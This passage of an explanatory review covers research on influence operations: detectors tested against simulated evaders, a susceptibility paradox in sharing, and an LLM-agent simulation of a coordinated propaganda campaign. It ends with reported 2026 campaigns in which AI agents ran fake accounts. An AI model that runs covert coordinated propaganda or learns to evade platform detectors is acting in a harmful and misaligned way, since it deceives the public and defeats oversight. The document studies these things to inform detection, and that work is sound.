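One TikTok group used nearly the same hashtags as another but in a different order, which the researchers took as a possible attempt to avoid detection. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how well detectors work against new and changing opponents. They trained detectors on 12 of Twitter's published campaigns and held back eight others. They also built simulated operators that choose the emotion, type and timing of each post and learn from whether a detector catches them.

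One of the existing detectors they tested combines similarity networks, as the 2023 study did. Another, IOHunter, comes from Luceri, Minici, Ferrara and a colleague, and adds a language model's analysis of the posts. Tian and Rizoiu trained their own detector, IO-AI, against the simulated operators. The scores are macro-F1 on test sets with equal numbers of campaign and organic accounts. The last column is for operators that had practised against a separate detector.

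| Detector | Familiar campaigns | New campaign, known state | Unseen state | Simulated evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 88% | 66% | 52% | 26% |
| Combined similarity networks | 89% | 77% | 70% | 59% |
| IOHunter | 92% | 83% | 79% | 60% |
| IO-AI, archived campaigns only | 90% | 76% | 62% | 28% |
| IO-AI, full training | 91% | 86% | 81% | 78% |

All the detectors do about equally well on familiar campaigns, so a high score on those is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on the next one. Scores drop less for detectors that compare accounts than for those that use only text, which supports the move from studying single accounts to studying groups. But even their scores drop by about 30 points against the simulated evaders.

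IO-AI has a large lead in the last column partly because it was trained against operators of this kind. On real campaigns by states that were not in its training data, it beats IOHunter by only two points, less than the variation between training runs. It is unclear how closely real operators resemble the simulated ones. Simulated operators that learned only to attract engagement generally became easier to catch, because they adopted the fast, emotional retweeting that detectors had already learned to recognize from past campaigns.

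### The susceptibility paradox

Detecting a campaign doesn't show whom it influences, a question Luceri returned to in *The Susceptibility Paradox in Online Social Influence* (Luceri, Ye and colleagues, 2024). The paradox is that people's friends are, on average, more susceptible to influence than the people themselves. It extends the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. This happens because someone with 100 friends appears on 100 people's lists, while someone with two appears on only two.

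The researchers used two sets of tweets from 2020, one about the US election and one about COVID-19. They could not see what people read, so they assumed that once a user had retweeted, quoted or replied to someone, the user saw everything that person posted afterwards. Two users counted as friends if each had interacted with the other. This left about 50,000 users with friends in the election data and 74,000 in the COVID data. Each user got two scores:

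influence-driven rate = links shared after seeing them / all links seen

spontaneous rate = links shared without seeing them first / all links shared

For example, if a user sees 200 links and shares 10, four of which were among the 200, the user's influence-driven rate is 4/200, or 2 per cent, and the spontaneous rate is 6/10, or 60 per cent.

In the election data, 54.1 per cent of users had a lower influence-driven rate than the average of their friends. When only mutual retweets counted as friendship, the figure was 50.1 per cent. The average rate was 0.7 per cent for users and 0.8 per cent for friends. For spontaneous sharing, by contrast, friends usually had the lower rate.

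The paradox is therefore real in these data but small. When the researchers shuffled the friendships at random, the figure rose from 54.1 to 79.8 per cent. This is probably because most users have very low rates and a few have much higher ones, so the average of almost any group is above the typical user's rate. In the real network, people tend to be friends with others whose rates are similar to their own, which weakens the paradox.

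This homophily is the stronger result. The average influence-driven rate of a user's friends explained 36 per cent of the variation between users in the election data and 28 per cent in the COVID data, compared with about 13 per cent for spontaneous sharing. As in Luceri's doctoral work, the method cannot fully separate influence from shared taste. Luceri and colleagues suggest that platforms could use the pattern to find and protect vulnerable groups. People running an influence operation could also use it to choose targets.

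## AI-generated content and AI agents, 2023–2026

Luceri used large language models (LLMs) to detect influence operations before he studied how operators might use LLMs. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media*, Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023) tested Llama 2, Meta's publicly downloadable model, on operations linked to Russia, Ecuador, Venezuela, and Egypt and the UAE. When they asked the model whether a tweet belonged to an operation, it did no better than guessing. After further training on labelled tweets, its AUC was 70 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for an older language-based method.

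The model did better on whole accounts. Given a list of the hashtags, websites and users an account had mentioned, the trained model reached an average AUC of 91 per cent, compared with 68 for the older method. Adding more kinds of information generally made the results worse. The test accounts were new to the model but came from later stages of the same four operations. The model may have learned the hashtags and websites each operation used most, which would help less with a new operation.

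### AI-generated posts in the 2024 election

Two years later the group measured how much AI-generated material people were posting. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, including Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) examined 24.7 million tweets and 2.5 million images about the US presidential election, from July to September 2024.

For text, they trained a classifier on 12,000 tweets that people wrote about the 2020 election, before ChatGPT existed, and 12,000 imitations by four LLMs. For images, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, whether each one was AI-generated, and got a usable answer for about 90 per cent of them. On test sets with equal numbers of human-made and AI-generated items, both detectors had an F1 score of 96 per cent.

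The detectors flagged 1.37 per cent of the tweets and 12.33 per cent of the images. About 5.5 per cent of all users posted at least one AI-generated tweet, and 23 per cent of those who posted images posted at least one that was AI-generated.

False alarms could account for a good part of this. If the image detector catches 96 per cent of AI-generated images and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the others, a true share of about 9 per cent would produce the reported 12 per cent, and three in ten flagged images would be human-made. The text detector must have a lower false-alarm rate, since it flagged only 1.37 per cent of tweets, but even a 1 per cent rate would explain most of those. The test images also differed from election posts. The human-made ones came from a general collection of web pictures, and many of the AI-generated ones came from galleries where people display their work.

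Chen and colleagues reported that 3 per cent of text sharers posted 80 per cent of the AI-generated tweets, and 10 per cent of image sharers posted 80 per cent of the AI-generated images. These percentages must refer to everyone who posted text or images, not only to those who posted AI-generated content. The data contain about 340,000 AI-generated tweets by 171,000 users. If 3 per cent of those users had posted 80 per cent of the tweets, the other 166,000 would have posted only 68,000 between them, which is impossible because each posted at least one.

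Three per cent of the 3.1 million users is about 93,000 people, more than half of those who posted any AI-generated text. The equivalent share for images is about 43 per cent. A small share of accounts therefore posted most of the material mainly because most accounts posted none. The researchers noted that fake news was far more concentrated in 2016, when 0.1 per cent of users shared about 80 per cent of it.

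The researchers also studied "superspreaders", the top 1 per cent of the more active accounts by h-index. An h-index of 5 means that five of an account's AI-generated posts each got at least five retweets. Of the 128 image superspreaders, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 had no clear affiliation. The text superspreaders were almost evenly split, 77 to 74. About 83 per cent of the image group paid for X Premium, which makes an account's replies more prominent. Superspreaders also had higher Botometer scores than other accounts, though the doubts about that tool apply here too. The researchers checked the politics of superspreaders only, so the image group may lean right because people who posted election images on X generally leaned right.

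The published version, *Synthetic politics* (2025), covers only images and adds an analysis of how users responded to them. It is unclear whether AI generation itself makes an image more popular. *The Meme Is the Message*, a separate study of 239,526 Instagram images from the same election, reports that being a meme predicted engagement better than being AI-generated, although AI-generated memes had an additional advantage.

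### A simulated campaign

In these data, people could still have been choosing what to post and when. For the group's next study, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a small imitation of X with 50 generative agents, simulated users whose posts and actions were chosen by an LLM, Llama 3.3 70B.

Ten of them were campaign agents tasked with promoting a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were organic users. The researchers based their profiles on real Twitter users from 2020, half of whom shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

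Each run lasted 50 rounds. In every round an agent received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half picked at random from the rest. It could then post, comment, re-share, follow someone or stay silent, drawing on a record of its past interactions and of how others had responded to its posts. The researchers ran the simulation ten times under each of three conditions:

- Shared goal: campaign agents knew the aim but not who else was working towards it.
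- Known teammates: they also received the names of the other campaign agents.
- Collective planning: in addition, they met in private every five rounds, reviewed their results and each made three recommendations. A separate agent sent the five most popular ones back to the group.

The table gives the averages. Density is the share of possible links between campaign agents that actually formed. Co-retweet similarity measures shared retweets and comes from Luceri's 2023 work on coordinated accounts. A cascade is a post and all the re-shares and comments that follow from it. Audience diversity is higher when a campaign agent's interactions are spread evenly over many organic users.

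| | Shared goal | Known teammates | Collective planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Share of their comments that went to teammates | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Density of links between them | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text similarity of their posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Co-retweet similarity | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
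| Re-shares by organic users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by organic users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average cascade size | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |
| Audience diversity | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

Much of the coordination was already present in the first condition, where campaign agents had only a shared goal and 83% of their re-shares went to teammates. If all agents had posted equally often and campaign agents had re-shared at random, the share would have been about 18%. The high share is not very surprising, since agents told to promote the same candidate and hashtag will tend to pick out posts that mention them.

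Organic users re-shared campaign posts more often under the second and third conditions, but they did not comment more, and the audience did not become more diverse. Organic users who agreed with the campaign's politics adopted the hashtag sooner and in greater numbers than those who opposed them. The hashtag figures in the table appear to include the campaign agents' own posts, so part of the increase may come from the campaign itself.

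The researchers also ran a larger version with 100 campaign agents and 400 organic users over 300 rounds. To save computing time, each agent had a 4 per cent chance of acting in any round. The network was much sparser, but the pattern was similar. Density was 0.028 with a shared goal, 0.044 with known teammates and 0.048 with collective planning. In the same order, co-retweet similarity was 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40, and average cascade size was 2.22, 2.67 and 2.71. The paper reports no variation between runs for this version, which suggests one run per condition.

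### Is knowing one's teammates enough?

Orlando and colleagues' main claim is that just telling agents who their teammates are can produce nearly as much coordination as collective planning. This holds for some measures: in the smaller simulation, planning added nothing to re-shares to teammates or to density. But planning raised co-retweet similarity more than knowing teammates did. Knowing teammates accounted for 0.03 of the total increase of 0.08 in the smaller simulation, and 0.04 of 0.12 in the larger one.

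The word "simply" has a more serious problem. The main text states that the conditions differ only in the information available to the agents, and that none includes explicit coordination guidelines. But the instructions printed in the appendix show that agents in the second condition were given their teammates' names and told that they had to coordinate with them. The appendix itself describes this addition as "explicit instructions for coordination".

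The agents received no specific tactics, which may be what the researchers meant by "guidelines", but they were ordered to work together as well as told who was on their team. The rise from 0.83 to 0.96 could be due to the names, the order or both, and the design cannot separate their effects. The researchers do not mention this in their discussion of the paper's limitations.

It would help to test two more conditions, one in which agents get only the names and another in which they get only the order and have to work out from the posts who their allies are. If the names alone raised the figure to about 0.96, the claim would hold.

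The comparison between the second and third conditions is sounder, because both groups had their teammates' names and the same order to coordinate. It supports a narrower conclusion, that such agents will support each other about as closely without planning sessions as with them, so an operator would not need to script their behaviour. The researchers also suggest that platform features that reveal who is on the same side may be enough to set off organised behaviour, but that depends on the effect of names alone, which they did not test.

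The same difficulty affects how Orlando and colleagues interpret the agents' own explanations. One agent wrote that it wanted to re-share a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. The researchers call this a light form of social learning, in which agents imitate what works for their peers. The agent could also have been following its order to support the team.

An earlier version by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), under the same title, reports three runs per condition instead of ten. Most of the figures differ slightly, but the hashtag table is identical, including the standard deviations, as are the figures for audience diversity and for re-shares and comments per post. The published version does not explain the overlap, so it is unclear whether the identical figures reflect three runs or ten.

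The researchers acknowledge that they used one model and one hashtag, that the simulated platform had no moderation and never suspended accounts, and that campaign agents made up a larger share of users than in real operations. They therefore present the results as a comparison between conditions, not an estimate of real-world impact. They also tried smaller models, which often failed to write posts that fitted the campaign. That obstacle has probably shrunk, because open models have improved considerably since Llama 3.3.

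### What Luceri has said in public

In November 2024, Luceri told Lee that people who run campaigns could use AI to produce content faster and tailor propaganda to specific groups. He and his colleagues had just exposed the network of accounts promoting Donald Trump, some of which posted AI-generated images.

By March 2026, Luceri was discussing autonomous propaganda campaigns. "This is not a future threat: It's already technically possible," he told Ballon (2026) in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, a USC article about the simulation. He said that even simple agents could coordinate without human control, and that disinformation campaigns could soon be fully automated and "much harder to detect".

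The simulation supports part of this claim. Once the researchers had set the goal, chosen the team and written the instructions, the agents ran the campaign without further help. But they did not have to open accounts, avoid suspension or persuade real people. The smaller models also had trouble, which makes the word "simple" questionable.

The researchers did not test whether such campaigns are harder to detect. An LLM can word every post differently, which defeats a search for copied text, but the campaign agents' behaviour still stood out. Their co-retweet similarity was about two and a half to three times the 0.11 measured for organic users. This fits the advice Luceri and his co-authors gave in the same article, that platforms should look less at single posts and more at how accounts behave together. However, these agents had no instructions to hide. When Tian and Rizoiu let simulated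 operators practise against a detector, even methods that compare accounts did much worse.

Luceri also doubted that platforms would act. He told Ballon that removing bots aggressively could reduce the number of active users, and that companies that depend on keeping people on their pages might not want that. The motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. X and TikTok had left up most of the accounts his group identified in 2024, which could also mean they were unsure the accounts were fake.

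### The campaigns of September 2026

Six months after Luceri's remarks, the *New York Times* reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built AI agents from Chinese open models and released hundreds of them on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok to run influence operations (reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, 2026). US officials and security researchers said that the agents opened fake accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. The officials called this one of the first cases in which agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. Because anyone can run an open model on their own machines, no AI company can shut such a system down.

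Investigators attributed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, criticised the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

This supports the possibility of full automation better than the simulation does, because it includes opening accounts. But it comes mostly from unnamed officials, who described the campaigns as crude. One of the Israeli cases is also disputed. The officials said agents from IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, had created thousands of accounts to comment on Israel's coming election. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, reported the company's response. Its co-founder said it had been doing defensive research. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000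 existing accounts, about 1,000 of which worked, and that the agents were not very successful at boosting engagement.

The practice also does not seem to have become widespread. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, reports that Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026. The number of accounts did not increase much, and operators were reusing old accounts instead of having agents create new ones. The analysis can only count accounts that someone has recognised as fake, so it would miss agents that blend in well.

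Luceri told Ballon that the worst outcome would be a change in what people believe. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an article for the legal and security website Lawfare, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The simulation cannot show whether such campaigns change people's opinions, because its organic users were also LLMs and the researchers measured hashtags and re-shares, not beliefs. The Iranian accounts' follower count doesn't show this either, because many of those followers may have already disliked the Republican Party and some may have been bots.
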